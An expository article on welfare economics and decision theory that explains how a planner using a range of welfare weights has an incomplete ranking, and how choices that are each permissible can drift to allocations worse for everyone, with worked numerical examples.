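# How a planner with an incomplete social ranking can be led to outcomes worse for everyone

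## Allocations that a range of welfare weights leaves unranked

In welfare economics and moral philosophy, a social ranking orders outcomes from better to worse, taking into account everyone affected. A planner, meaning whoever has to choose among the outcomes (a ministry, a charity, a computer program), needs such a ranking because most policies help some people at the expense of others. A social ranking is incomplete if, for some pairs of outcomes, neither is better and the two are not equally good. Many economists and philosophers defend incomplete rankings, but a planner using one can make a series of choices, each permissible on its own, and end up with an outcome that is worse for everybody than one it could have had. Some philosophers conclude that a rational ranking must be complete, while others keep the incomplete ranking and look for a better way of choosing with it.

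### Two people and three allocations

An example with two people shows how gaps in the ranking arise. The planner considers three allocations, A = (10, 10), B = (4, 14) and C = (8, 8), where the first number is person 1's welfare and the second is person 2's. A and C each give both people equal welfare, but A gives each person two units more than C. Of the three allocations, B gives person 2 the most welfare and person 1 the least.

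The planner compares allocations by multiplying each person's welfare by a weight and adding the results. The two weights sum to one, so if person 1 has weight w, person 2 has weight 1 − w, and an allocation (x, y) has the weighted total wx + (1 − w)y. The planner accepts every w from 1/3 to 2/3 as reasonable, and these are its admissible weights.

Both people get 10 in A and 8 in C, so the weighted totals are 10 for A and 8 for C whatever the weights. The weighted total for B is 4w + 14(1 − w), or 14 − 10w, which falls as w, the weight on person 1, rises.

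| Weight on person 1 | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10 | 10.67 | 8 | B, A, C |
| 2/5 | 10 | 10 | 8 | A and B level, then C |
| 1/2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | A, B, C |
| 3/5 | 10 | 8 | 8 | A, then B and C level |
| 2/3 | 10 | 7.33 | 8 | A, C, B |

For this planner, one allocation is better than another if its weighted total is at least as high under every admissible weight and higher under at least one. The totals are linear in w, so it is enough to check the two ends of the range. A is better than C because A's total is 10 and C's is 8 at every weight. B has a higher total than A when w is below 2/5 and a lower one when w is above 2/5. The same switch happens between B and C at 3/5. B is therefore unranked against both A and C.

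Comparing gains and losses gives the same result. With weights between 1/3 and 2/3, a unit of welfare for one person counts between half and twice as much as a unit for the other. The planner therefore approves any change in which the winner gains at least twice what the loser gives up, and rejects any change in which the winner gains half of the loss or less. It leaves changes between these limits unranked. Moving from A to B costs person 1 six units and gives person 2 four, while moving from C to B costs person 1 four and gives person 2 six. Both changes fall between the limits, so the planner does not rank B against A or C.

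### Why accept a range

A weight of exactly 1/2 assumes that someone can measure one person's gain and another's loss on a common scale. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, described the two positions that had received nearly all the attention until then. He attributed to Alfred Marshall the view that welfare is fully comparable between people, and to Lionel Robbins the view that it is not comparable at all. Sen pointed out that people often make judgements that require some comparability but not full comparability, and he developed a continuum of assumptions between the two positions, which he called partial comparability.

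Sen's standard example is the burning of Rome. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) says one can accept without much difficulty that the emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost, even with no idea how to match everybody's utilities unit for unit.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, restates the model that Sen built on this intuition. Social welfare is a weighted sum of utilities, and the list of weights is an unknown member of a convex cone, a set containing every positive multiple and every mixture of its members. With two people and weights that sum to one, the cone reduces to an interval for one person's weight, such as 1/3 to 2/3. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, varied the idea by letting a person's relative importance differ between social states, so that, in one sense,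 people have a larger say in the decisions they feel more strongly about.

Calling the weight "unknown" suggests that a true weight exists, but a planner may instead hold the range as a considered view. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is finished. He imagines a man, Ashraf, who can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh, in which nobody would die, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think the matter through as far as anyone could and still find that neither rescue is at least as good as the other. Sen does not consider this a failure to reach an answer, because each comparison has a definite one: "x is at least as good as y" is false, and so is "y is at least as good as x".

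If the planner uses a range only because it doesn't know the true weight, it could assign probabilities to the possible weights and use the average. If it thinks all weights from 1/3 to 2/3 are equally likely, the expected total of any allocation is its total at w = 1/2, which gives the complete ranking A, B, C. Sen accepts this kind of reasoning about uncertain consequences when reliable probabilities exist. The planner keeps the range if it has no such probabilities, or if the dispute is about how much each person *ought* to count and the planner sees no unknown fact behind it.

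A planner with a range of weights can still rank many allocations. Pivato notes that crude comparisons are enough for many public questions, such as whether to spend public money on disaster relief or to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. Sen likewise holds that quite limited comparability is often enough for a decision. In the example, any range of weights that stays between 2/5 and 3/5 ranks all three allocations, with A first and C last, so the planner doesn't have to pick a single weight.

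*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) lists Sen's acceptance of incomplete rankings as one response to conflicts among principles of social choice, but objects that it often remains unclear how and why a given pair can be compared. A range of weights explains how, since the test is explicit and anybody can carry it out. It is harder to explain why the range should end at 2/3 rather than 0.67. A planner that finds an exact weight arbitrary has replaced it with two exact limits, and some allocations will change from ranked to unranked if either limit moves slightly.

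Gaps in the planner's ranking can also come from individuals who cannot compare some of the options themselves. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) proposes an axiom that the planner should reserve judgement on two options if no individual can compare them. In the running example, each person can rank A, B and C. Person 1's welfare is highest in A, then C, then B, and person 2's is highest in B, then A, then C. The gaps arise only when the planner weighs one person's welfare against the other's.

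### Completeness, transitivity and gaps

A ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, one is better or the two are equally good. Here, two allocations are equally good, meaning the planner is indifferent between them, if they have the same weighted total under every admissible weight. If two allocations have equal totals at two different weights, each person must get the same in both. So with two people and a range of weights, no two different allocations are equally good. A and B have equal totals only at w = 2/5, so they are not equally good.

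Neither A nor B is better, and they are not equally good, so the ranking has a gap between them. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, calls such a pair incommensurable and lists several possible sources, including goods that differ too much in kind to compare precisely and people's limited access to their own preferences. A gap differs from a tie because slightly improving one allocation always breaks a tie but may not close a gap.

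The planner's ranking is incomplete but still transitive, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. If the planner ranks x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then at every admissible weight x's total is at least as high as y's, and y's is at least as high as z's. So x's total is at least as high as z's at every admissible weight, and the planner ranks x at least as good as z. Bradley describes the general pattern. If one option counts as preferred only when every ranking in a set of complete rankings prefers it, the resulting ranking is transitive but may be incomplete. Fixing a single admissible weight, such as 1/2, gives a completion, which is a complete ranking that keeps every judgement of the incomplete one.

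Being unranked is not transitive. In the table, A and B are unranked, and so are B and C, but A is better than C. B comes above A only when the weight on person 1 is below 2/5, and C comes above B only when it is above 3/5, so no single weight ranks C above B and B above A. A gives each person two more units than C, so it ranks higher at every admissible weight. Someone who read "unranked" as "roughly equal" would expect A and C to be roughly equal too, and would overlook this loss in moving from A to C.

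### Dominance with and without weights

An allocation is Pareto-dominated if another available allocation is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. A Pareto-dominates C, and establishing this requires no welfare weights.

An allocation can be worse under all admissible weights without being Pareto-dominated. For example, A does not Pareto-dominate (11, 7), because person 1 does better in (11, 7). But the weighted total of (11, 7) is 7 + 4w, which runs from 8.33 to 9.67 over the admissible range and so is always below A's total of 10. The planner ranks it below A because one extra unit for person 1 does not make up for three fewer for person 2 at any weight the planner accepts. If the planner chose (11, 7) when it could have had A, only person 2 would have a complaint, whereas both people would have one if it chose C.

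A planner who admits every weight w from 0 to 1 ranks one allocation above another exactly when the first Pareto-dominates the second. Only person 1 counts at w = 1 and only person 2 counts at w = 0, so an allocation whose total is at least as high at both weights must give each person at least as much. Its total is then higher at some weight exactly when somebody gets more. This planner still ranks A above C but can no longer rank A against (11, 7), or even against (10.01, 0), because an allocation cannot rank above another if it gives either person even slightly less.

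*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* finds a similar deadlock in social rankings that don't compare welfare between people. Under its standard assumptions, every individual must have a kind of veto. Narrowing the range of weights gradually removes this veto. As Pivato observes, Sen's ranking is more complete than the Pareto ranking and less complete than the utilitarian one, which uses a single set of weights and leaves no allocations unranked.

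### What the planner may choose

A planner often has to act before its ranking is complete, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls decisional inescapability. A rule to choose the best option cannot then settle the choice between A and B, because the best option must be at least as good as every other, and neither A nor B is ranked at least as good as the other.

Sen's remedy is to require only that the chosen option be maximal, rather than optimal. In *Reason and Justice*, he calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better than it. Every optimal option is maximal, but in an unranked pair both options are maximal and neither is optimal. His example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks because it cannot tell which is better. Either haystack would have been a reasonable choice,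 since starving was worse than both.

Maximality is the rule that a planner may choose any maximal option, and a choice that satisfies it is a permissible choice. Bradley finds the principle fairly commonly accepted, though he goes on to reject it. Applied to the three allocations, it gives these results:

| Menu | Permissible choices |
|---|---|
| A and B | A or B |
| B and C | B or C |
| A and C | A |
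| A, B and C | A or B |

C is permissible when the only alternative is B, and it stops being permissible as soon as A joins the menu.

Maximality also permits a planner to choose an option that nobody with a definite weight in the range would rank first. Suppose we add (5, 13) to the menu of A and B. Its total is 13 − 8w, which is higher than A's at w = 1/3 and lower at w = 2/3, so the two are unranked. It is also unranked against B, whose total is higher when w is below 1/2 and lower when w is above 1/2. The new allocation is therefore permissible. But it does not come first under any admissible weight, because B beats it whenever w is below 1/2 and A beats it whenever w is above 3/8.

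Decision theorists draw such problems as decision trees, which consist of nodes joined by branches. At a choice node the planner picks a branch, at a chance node events outside its control determine the branch, and every path ends in an outcome. Each menu in the table corresponds to a tree with one choice node and a branch for each allocation. In such a tree, a planner that could choose A is never permitted to choose C. If a branch leads to another choice node, the part of the tree that starts there is a sub-tree with its own menu. A may no longer be on that menu, so the planner can permissibly give up A for B and then B for C.

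## How small improvements show that unranked does not mean equally good

If a planner may choose either A = (10, 10) or B = (4, 14), the two options may be tied or unranked. A single choice doesn't show which, because the planner may take either option in both cases, so a sceptic might say that the ranking has ties but no gaps. The usual test is to improve one option slightly, which always breaks a tie but may leave unranked options unranked. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

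### The argument and its sources

The statistician Leonard Savage anticipated the argument in a 1954 remark. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* traces its first full statement to Ronald de Sousa (1974), who describes a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. If she really were indifferent, she should prefer $1,500 to her virtue as strongly as she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. She doesn't, and de Sousa concludes that the alternatives are incomparable for her.

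Joseph Raz (1986) made the same point about value, using the example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) summarise his test in *Small amendment arguments*: two valuable options are incomparable if neither is better and there can be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

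Ruth Chang gave the small-improvement argument its best-known form in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), having called it the strongest existing argument for incomparability in 1997. She compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, choosing the details so that neither is better as a career. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than before, but it does not seem to follow that it is now better than the philosophical one.

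For the planner, with A+ standing for a slightly improved A, the argument has four premises:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.

If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. That contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better than the other, they are unranked.

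### How large an improvement the gap can absorb

Let A+ be (10.5, 10.5), which gives each person half a unit more than A. Its weighted total is 10.5 at every weight, so it is better than A. B's total is 14 − 10w, where w is the weight on person 1, and this is above 10.5 when w is below 0.35. The admissible weights start at 1/3, so B has the higher total at some of them and A+ at others, which leaves the two unranked.

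The same calculation works for any allocation (x, x) that gives both people equal welfare. Its total is higher than B's when w is above (14 − x)/10.

| Equal allocation | Higher total than B when w is above | Ranking against B |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 0.70 | B is better |
| (8, 8) | 0.60 | unranked |
| (10, 10) | 0.40 | unranked |
| (10.5, 10.5) | 0.35 | unranked |
| (10.7, 10.7) | 0.33 | equal allocation is better |

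The limits are B's lowest and highest totals, 7.33 and 10.67. Raising A by about 0.67 units per person is enough to make it better than B, and lowering it by about 2.67 is enough to make it worse. C = (8, 8) gives each person only two units less than A, so it is also unranked against B.

The distance between the limits is 3.33, which is the 10-unit difference between the two people's welfare in B multiplied by the width of the range of weights, 1/3. The options can therefore remain unranked after larger changes when B is more unequal or the planner accepts a wider range of weights. With a single weight, the distance is zero and any improvement breaks the tie.

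The size of the improvement needed also depends on who gets it. If only person 2 gains, A becomes better than B once it reaches (10, 11). If only person 1 gains, A has to reach (12, 10), because B does best when the weight on person 1's welfare is at its lowest, 1/3.

None of this proves that a planner *should* use a range of weights, since the range's test for "better" already allows some pairs to go unranked. The argument is more useful to someone who has no formula and judges each pair directly. If that person thinks that neither A nor B is better, and that adding half a unit for everyone to one of them would still leave neither better, no single weight can reproduce those judgements.

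### What the argument assumes about transitivity

Premise 4 follows from transitivity and says that if x is better than y, and y and z are equally good, then x is better than z. Some versions of the argument omit this premise and instead allow equally good options to replace each other in any comparison. Raleigh points out that this amounts to the same assumption, because allowing such replacements already implies premise 4.

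Raleigh then reverses the argument. Someone convinced that every ranking must be complete can accept that neither A nor B is better and conclude that they are equally good. If they also accept that A+ is better than A but not better than B, they must conclude that transitivity fails. These judgements are compatible with completeness or with transitivity, but not with both, so in Raleigh's view the example alone gives no reason to give up completeness instead of transitivity. An orthodox decision theorist who wants to keep both has to reject the judgements.

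Raleigh's objection has force against anyone who starts from bare judgements about careers. It is weaker against the planner, because the planner's definition of "better" makes its ranking transitive whatever the admissible weights are. The planner could avoid the gap only by changing what it means by "better" or "equally good".

Van Hees and colleagues work out exactly how much transitivity the argument needs. They note that an improvement is only one of three small amendments that could reveal a gap, and each amendment needs a different part of transitivity:

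| Amendment to x | What it reveals about x and y | Condition needed to infer a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement, x+ | x+ is better than x but not better than y | If a is better than b, and b and c are equally good, a is better than c |
| Slight worsening, x− | x is better than x−, but y is not better than x− | If a and b are equally good, and b is better than c, a is better than c |
| Neutral variant | The variant is exactly as good as x, but is better or worse than y | If a and b are equally good, and b and c are equally good, so are a and c |

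In each case neither x nor y is better than the other, and the argument is valid if and only if the ranking of the three options meets the condition in the last column. A planner can test the worsening with (9, 9), which is worse than A but not worse than B. For the neutral variant, van Hees and colleagues imagine a music lover who enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and prefers the second to a Wagner opera, but has no preference between the first and the opera. A planner with a fully transitive ranking can never be in her position, because if the second concert is better than the opera and the first is exactly as good as the second, the first must also be better than the opera.

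A weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is enough to show that at least one pair of the three options is unranked, though not which pair. It requires that in any chain where each option is at least as good as the next, the last option is never better than the first. Van Hees and colleagues prove that in a small-amendment case the ranking of the three options is Suzumura-consistent exactly when it is incomplete.

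Van Hees and colleagues also argue that these cases need not threaten rational choice. As far as an observer can tell, the agent's ranking might be complete and merely free of cycles of strict preference, in which case there is always an optimal option. If the ranking is incomplete but Suzumura-consistent, no cycle in it contains a strict preference. They take this to rule out money pumps, which are series of offers that leave an agent with less than it could have kept for free. They conclude that small amendments may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete.

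The running example gives reason to doubt that this helps much. Suppose the planner relabels every gap as a tie. Its ranking is now complete and has no cycle of strict preference. A ties with B, B ties with C, and A is better than C. Both options are optimal on the menu of A and B, and likewise on the menu of B and C. Maximality permitted the same choices, so the planner can still give up A for B and then B for C.

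Keeping the gaps in the ranking does not block that route either. The ranking of A, B and C is Suzumura-consistent, because Suzumura consistency restricts chains of comparisons and the only comparison here between different options is that A is better than C. Van Hees and colleagues rely on what Richard Bradley calls strong maximality, a stricter standard of choice than maximality. But any standard that depends only on the current menu and permits either option when the two are unranked still allows the same two swaps.

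### Looking for gaps in people's choices

The small-improvement argument relies on readers sharing certain judgements. Economists have tried to test whether people's preferences have gaps. Ordinary choice experiments are poorly suited to this because subjects must pick one option from each menu, and the data look the same whether a pick reflects a preference, a tie or a gap.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people to rank monetary gambles, estimated their preferences from the rankings, and based the payments on those estimates. About 40% of the subjects expressed some incompleteness in their preferences, but infrequently. The extent of incompleteness was similar for people with precise and imprecise beliefs about the odds, and also when the odds were objective, so Nielsen and Rigotti infer that it comes more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise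 beliefs. When they forced subjects to choose, they saw more inconsistencies and preference reversals, as one would expect if some of those choices did not reflect a preference.

Another method is to let people choose more than one item. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, showed 138 subjects 50 menus of two to four items each, drawn from six pairs of £10 gift cards. Subjects could select as many items as they liked. One menu was later drawn for payment. Subjects who had selected everything on it received one of its items at random. Those who had selected only some later picked one item, and lost part of their cash reward if they picked one they had originally left out.

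Subjects selected both items in about 16% of the two-item menus. Gerasimou found that 100 of the 138 subjects came close to maximising a complete ranking, in that at most 15 of each person's 50 choices had to be set aside to make the rest fit. Of those 100, 83% had at least one tie in their estimated ranking. But people who can't rank two gift cards, even as equal, might also select both and let chance decide, so the design cannot show that every apparent tie is real. To distinguish ties from gaps in the ranking, an experiment needs something more, such as a small improvement to one item or the option to defer the decision at a small cost.

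Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, study what can be tested when the researcher does not control the menus. They show that without completeness, checking whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard and may even require infinite data, partly because each choice carries less information. If someone with a complete ranking picks x, then x is at least as good as everything else on the menu, but if the ranking may have gaps, the choice shows only that nothing else on the menu is better. Someone who picks B over A, C over B and A over C appears to have cyclic preferences, yet the planner's ranking permits all three choices. Cajueiro and Ribeiro also developed tools for such tests and used them to compare the complete and incomplete models on three existing experiments.

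A well-known finding in consumer research is that adding a slightly worse version of one option to a pair makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. Van Hees and colleagues trace this attraction effect to 1982 work by Joel Huber and co-authors. In the running example, C is a worse version of A, so adding C to the menu of A and B should draw some people towards A. Maximality permits both A and B with or without C. The effect suggests that people without a firm preference look for other grounds on which to decide, though it does not prove that there was a gap in their ranking.

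Unlike the planner, people may also violate transitivity. Raleigh cites an experiment by Messerli and Reuter (2016), which suggests that a significant majority would do so in hard choices of the kind Chang describes. This weakens the small-improvement argument as a description of how people think, though it doesn't show that violating transitivity is rational.

### Incomparability and parity

People who accept the judgements about A, A+ and B disagree about what they show. De Sousa and Raz take the simplest view, that A and B are incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. A planner who accepts this view may choose either one, but cannot defend the choice by saying that the chosen allocation was at least as good as the other.

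The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes another meaning of "incommensurable", which James Griffin calls trumping, where even the smallest amount of one value outranks any amount of another. This need not leave a gap in the ranking. A planner for whom the smallest gain to person 1 outweighed any loss to person 2 could rank every pair of allocations by comparing person 1's welfare first and using person 2's only to break ties.

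Chang argues that such options are comparable and stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument uses a chain of small steps. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post that sets out her reasoning, compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creative genius and adds Talentlessi, a very bad composer. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. A series of composers, each slightly more creative than the one before, could run from Talentlessi up to Mozart. If no small step along a single dimension can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The small-improvement argument has already ruled out the other three relations, which leaves parity.

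A similar series of allocations could start at (1, 1), which is worse than B, and rise in steps of a tenth of a unit to A. The step from (7.3, 7.3) to (7.4, 7.4) passes B's lowest total of 7.33, and the allocation goes from worse than B to unranked against it. For this planner, a small step does remove the ranking, because the equal allocation now has the higher total at weight 2/3. Chang could reply that the two allocations are on a par from that point on, but the example gives no independent support to her claim that small steps preserve comparability. Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* also focuses its criticism on this part of her argument.

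The planner's ranking does fit another account of parity. Some philosophers analyse value by the attitudes it is fitting to have, so that one thing is better than another if everyone ought to prefer it. Two things can be on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either. The planner regards both 1/3 and 2/3 as reasonable weights, and B comes first at 1/3 while A comes first at 2/3, so it is reasonable to prefer either one.

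In *Parity, interval value, and choice*, Chang argues that parity cannot be represented by giving each option an interval of values instead of a single number. This argument doesn't settle whether a range of weights can represent parity, because the planner compares totals one weight at a time, which gives different results from comparing whole intervals. B's total runs from 7.33 to 10.67, and the total of (4.5, 14.5) runs from 7.83 to 11.17. These intervals overlap, but (4.5, 14.5) is half a unit ahead of B at every weight.

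Chang also holds that parity has a role in practical reasoning that incomparability cannot have. The difference matters little for the planner's choices among A, B and C. If A and B are on a par, either is permissible, even after a slight improvement to one, and the planner can still exchange A for B and B for C.

### Vagueness and ignorance

John Broome proposes instead that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Just as there may be no fact about exactly how few hairs make a man bald, there may be none about exactly which weight the planner should use. On this view, it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, B is better than A, or they are equally good. Nicolas Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the small improvement argument cannot distinguish such indeterminacy from incomparability.

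Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for definite gaps. He relies on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose it is unclear whether 0.32 is an admissible weight on person 1. If it is not, and the range starts at 1/3, then (10.7, 10.7) is better than B. If it is, the two are unranked, because B's total at 0.32 is 10.8. It is false in both cases that B is better, and because the weight's status is unclear, it is not false that (10.7, 10.7) is better. By Broome's principle, (10.7, 10.7) is better than B, which contradicts the assumption that this was unclear.

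Any gap would therefore need perfectly sharp limits. Broome finds such limits implausible and concludes that what looks like a gap is entirely vagueness. A planner that insists on limits of exactly 1/3 and 2/3 has to defend them. One could instead reject Broome's principle. Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, doubts that vagueness excludes incommensurability and builds a formal model that allows both.

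Vagueness changes how the planner should judge a series of choices. Suppose it exchanges A for B and then B for C, which has a lower total than A at every weight. If the ranking is vague, at least one exchange made things worse however the vagueness is resolved, even if there is no fact about which one. If instead A and B are incomparable, and so are B and C, neither exchange made things worse, although the two together did.

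The remaining possibility is that there is a true weight and the planner doesn't know it. Raleigh attributes a similar view to Donald Regan, who held in 1989 that a fully rational person would never judge that A+ is better than A but not better than B, and should say only that she is uncertain which relations hold. Such uncertainty explains why the judgements seem natural. If all weights from 1/3 to 2/3 are equally likely, the chance that A is better than B is 80%. Improving A to (10.5, 10.5) raises the chance to 95%, so the planner still cannot be sure that the improved allocation is better than B.

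A planner that is uncertain about the true weight can still act on its best estimate, the average weight of 1/2, which ranks A first, B second and C third. The ranking it acts on is then complete, and it has no reason to exchange A for B, however little it knows. Nielsen and Rigotti's results offer little support for treating incompleteness as uncertainty, at least for individual tastes, because the incompleteness they found did not seem to come mainly from imprecise beliefs.

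The difference between a gap and an indeterminate comparison also affects the well-known money-pump argument for transitivity. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (Gustafsson 2016) argues that the argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

Suppose someone finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but does not find x at least as good as z. If her preferences are complete, she must prefer z to x. Starting with x, she would pay a little to exchange it for z, then accept y for z and x for y, ending up with x again but less money. If there is instead a gap between x and z, she does not prefer z and has no reason to pay for the first exchange. Indeterminacy does not protect her in this way, because on any resolution where x is not at least as good as z, completeness means she prefers z, and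 the exchanges can go ahead.

The small-improvement argument for incomplete preferences assumes a form of transitivity. If Gustafsson is right, the argument's conclusion removes one of the main reasons for accepting transitivity, so those who use the argument need to support that assumption in another way. The planner can appeal to its weights, which make its ranking transitive without relying on money-pump arguments.

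## How permissible choices add up to an outcome worse for everyone

The planner may exchange A = (10, 10) for B = (4, 14) and then B for C = (8, 8), which leaves both people worse off than they were under A. Drift occurs when permissible choices alone lead to an outcome dominated by one that was available. It can happen when a planner replaces one allocation with another or when the benefits of separate decisions add up. Something similar happens when chance determines which allocations are available.

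### Replacing one allocation with another

The planner compares weighted totals, so only the differences between two allocations matter to its ranking. After going from A to B to C, it may therefore make the same two changes again:

| Change for persons 1 and 2 | Resulting allocation |
|---|---|
| Start | (10, 10) |
| −6, +4 | (4, 14) |
| +4, −6 | (8, 8) |
| −6, +4 | (2, 12) |
| +4, −6 | (6, 6) |
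| −6, +4 | (0, 10) |
| +4, −6 | (4, 4) |

Each round trip leaves each person two units worse off. The planner would never exchange A for C directly, but A and C never appear on the same menu.

No admissible weight favours both exchanges, because every weight that ranks C above B also ranks A above B. To describe this pattern, Bradley imagines each admissible complete ranking as an "avatar", a fully opinionated version of the agent. Once the agent has given up an avatar's favourite option, that avatar recommends the best remaining option, even if every avatar would have rejected that option at the start.

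Bradley's example, which he credits to Brian Hedden, leads to a worse outcome without a round trip. Someone cannot rank a scuba holiday against a safari, and adding $50 in spending money to either one would not change that. On Monday she must add $50 to one of the holidays, and on Tuesday she chooses between them. She may permissibly add the money to the safari on Monday and take the scuba holiday on Tuesday, although she could have had the scuba holiday with the $50.

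The planner can lose welfare in the same way. Suppose it can add half a unit per person to either A or B before choosing between them. If it improves A to (10.5, 10.5), A is still unranked against B, so the planner may choose B. It then ends up with (4, 14), when improving B instead would have given it (4.5, 14.5).

The loss can also come from a step that the planner is required to take. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, describe an agent that swaps one option for another that it cannot rank against the first, pays ten cents to improve the new option, and then swaps back. Suppose the planner moves from A to B and can then improve B by half a unit per person for a fee of 0.1 per person. The result, (4.4, 14.4), is better than B, so the planner has to accept the improvement. It may then return to A, less the fee, which is (9.9, 9.9). Each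 repeat of the cycle leaves everyone another 0.1 worse off. Bales and colleagues leave open whether a decision theory for incomplete preferences can avoid such losses. Whether drift is irrational is a further question.

### Which ranges of weights allow a loss

The running example uses a fairly wide range of weights, but a much narrower one would also allow drift. Let the weight on person 1, w, lie anywhere from a to b, with both limits between 0 and 1. Taking p units from person 1 to give q units to person 2 changes the weighted total by (1 − w)q − wp. This is highest when person 1 counts least, at w = a. If a is less than b, the planner may make the change when it raises the total under at least one admissible weight, which requires (1 − a)q to be greater than ap:

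q/p > a/(1 − a)

Taking s units from person 2 to give r units to person 1 changes the total by wr − (1 − w)s. This is highest at w = b, so the planner may make the change when:

r/s > (1 − b)/b

With weights from 1/3 to 2/3, both limits are 1/2, and both exchanges in the running example exceed them with a ratio of 2/3.

The two exchanges together leave both people worse off if r < p and q < s, which makes (q/p) × (r/s) less than 1. Both exchanges are permissible only if the same product is greater than a(1 − b)/[b(1 − a)]. The product can meet both conditions only if a(1 − b) < b(1 − a), which simplifies to a < b.

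A losing round trip exists exactly when a is less than b. To construct one, choose numbers g and h such that a/(1 − a) < g < h < b/(1 − b). Take one unit from person 1 and give g units to person 2. Then take hr units from person 2 and give r units to person 1, where r is less than 1 but large enough that hr is greater than g. Both exchanges are permissible, but together they leave person 1 worse off by 1 − r and person 2 worse off by hr − g.

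Suppose the weights run only from 0.49 to 0.51. Both limits are then about 0.961, so the planner may take 100 units from person 1 to give 97 to person 2, and then take 100 from person 2 to give 97 to person 1. Each person loses three units. A narrower range slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. If every exchange takes the same amount, each person can lose just under 4% of that amount per pair of exchanges with this range, and just under half of it with weights from 1/3 to 2/3.

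A single fixed weight rules out the loss. No permissible exchange then lowers the weighted total, so no series of exchanges does either. An allocation that gives both people less than they started with has a lower total, so the planner can't reach it. At a weight of 1/2, for example, the planner refuses to exchange A for B. At 2/5, A and B are tied and it may accept B, but it then refuses C because the total would fall from 10 to 8.

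### Adding up benefits over time

In many decisions the planner doesn't replace what it chose before. A ministry that funds one programme this year and another next year usually leaves people with the benefits of both. Suppose the planner chooses between A and B in one period and between B and C in the next, and each person's welfare from the two periods adds up. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Combined welfare | Total at weight 1/3 | Total at weight 2/3 |
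|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | (14, 24) | 20.67 | 17.33 |
| A then C | (18, 18) | 18 | 18 |
| B then B | (8, 28) | 21.33 | 14.67 |
| B then C | (12, 22) | 18.67 | 15.33 |

Choosing B and then C gives each person two units less than choosing A and then B. The other three plans are unranked against each other, so a planner choosing among whole plans could pick any of them but would have to reject B then C. A planner that decides each period separately may choose B over A in the first and C over B in the second, and so end up with B then C.

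Compared with A then B, the losing plan changes the first period's allocation by (−6, +4) and the second's by (+4, −6). These are the same changes as in the round trip from A to C, so this form of drift also requires a range of weights. A planner that used one admissible weight in both periods would avoid it.

Keeping a running total does not prevent the loss. If the planner chose B in the first period, it then chooses between combined totals of (8, 28) and (12, 22). These differ by the same amounts as B and C, so they are also unranked, and the planner may still choose C. The planner can see the loss only by comparing its plan with one that began with A.

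The order of the decisions doesn't matter either. If one office chooses between A and B while another chooses between B and C on the same day, the benefits still add up to (12, 22) instead of (14, 24). Both offices can apply the same ranking correctly and together still produce a result worse for everyone than one they could have produced.

### When chance determines the menu

Suppose instead that the planner makes only one choice, and a fair coin determines the options. If the coin lands heads, the planner chooses between A and B, and if it lands tails, between B and C. A policy specifies what the planner will choose in each case.

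| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A if heads, B if tails | (10, 10) | (4, 14) | (7, 12) |
| B if heads, C if tails | (4, 14) | (8, 8) | (6, 11) |

Under the policy "B if heads, C if tails", each person's expected welfare is one unit lower. After heads, the planner turns down only A, which is not better than B, and after tails it turns down only B, which is not better than C. The final allocation is therefore never dominated by one that was available after the same result. This is drift only in the extended sense that the policy, judged before the toss, is worse for everyone.

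One principle that rules out this policy says that one policy is better than another if it gives every person higher expected welfare. A weaker principle, which looks only at each person's chances of reaching each level of welfare, is enough here. Under both policies, person 1 has a 50% chance of getting 4 and person 2 has a 50% chance of getting 14. The other 50% brings each of them 10 under "A if heads, B if tails" and 8 under "B if heads, C if tails", so even someone who dislikes risk should prefer "A if heads, B if tails".

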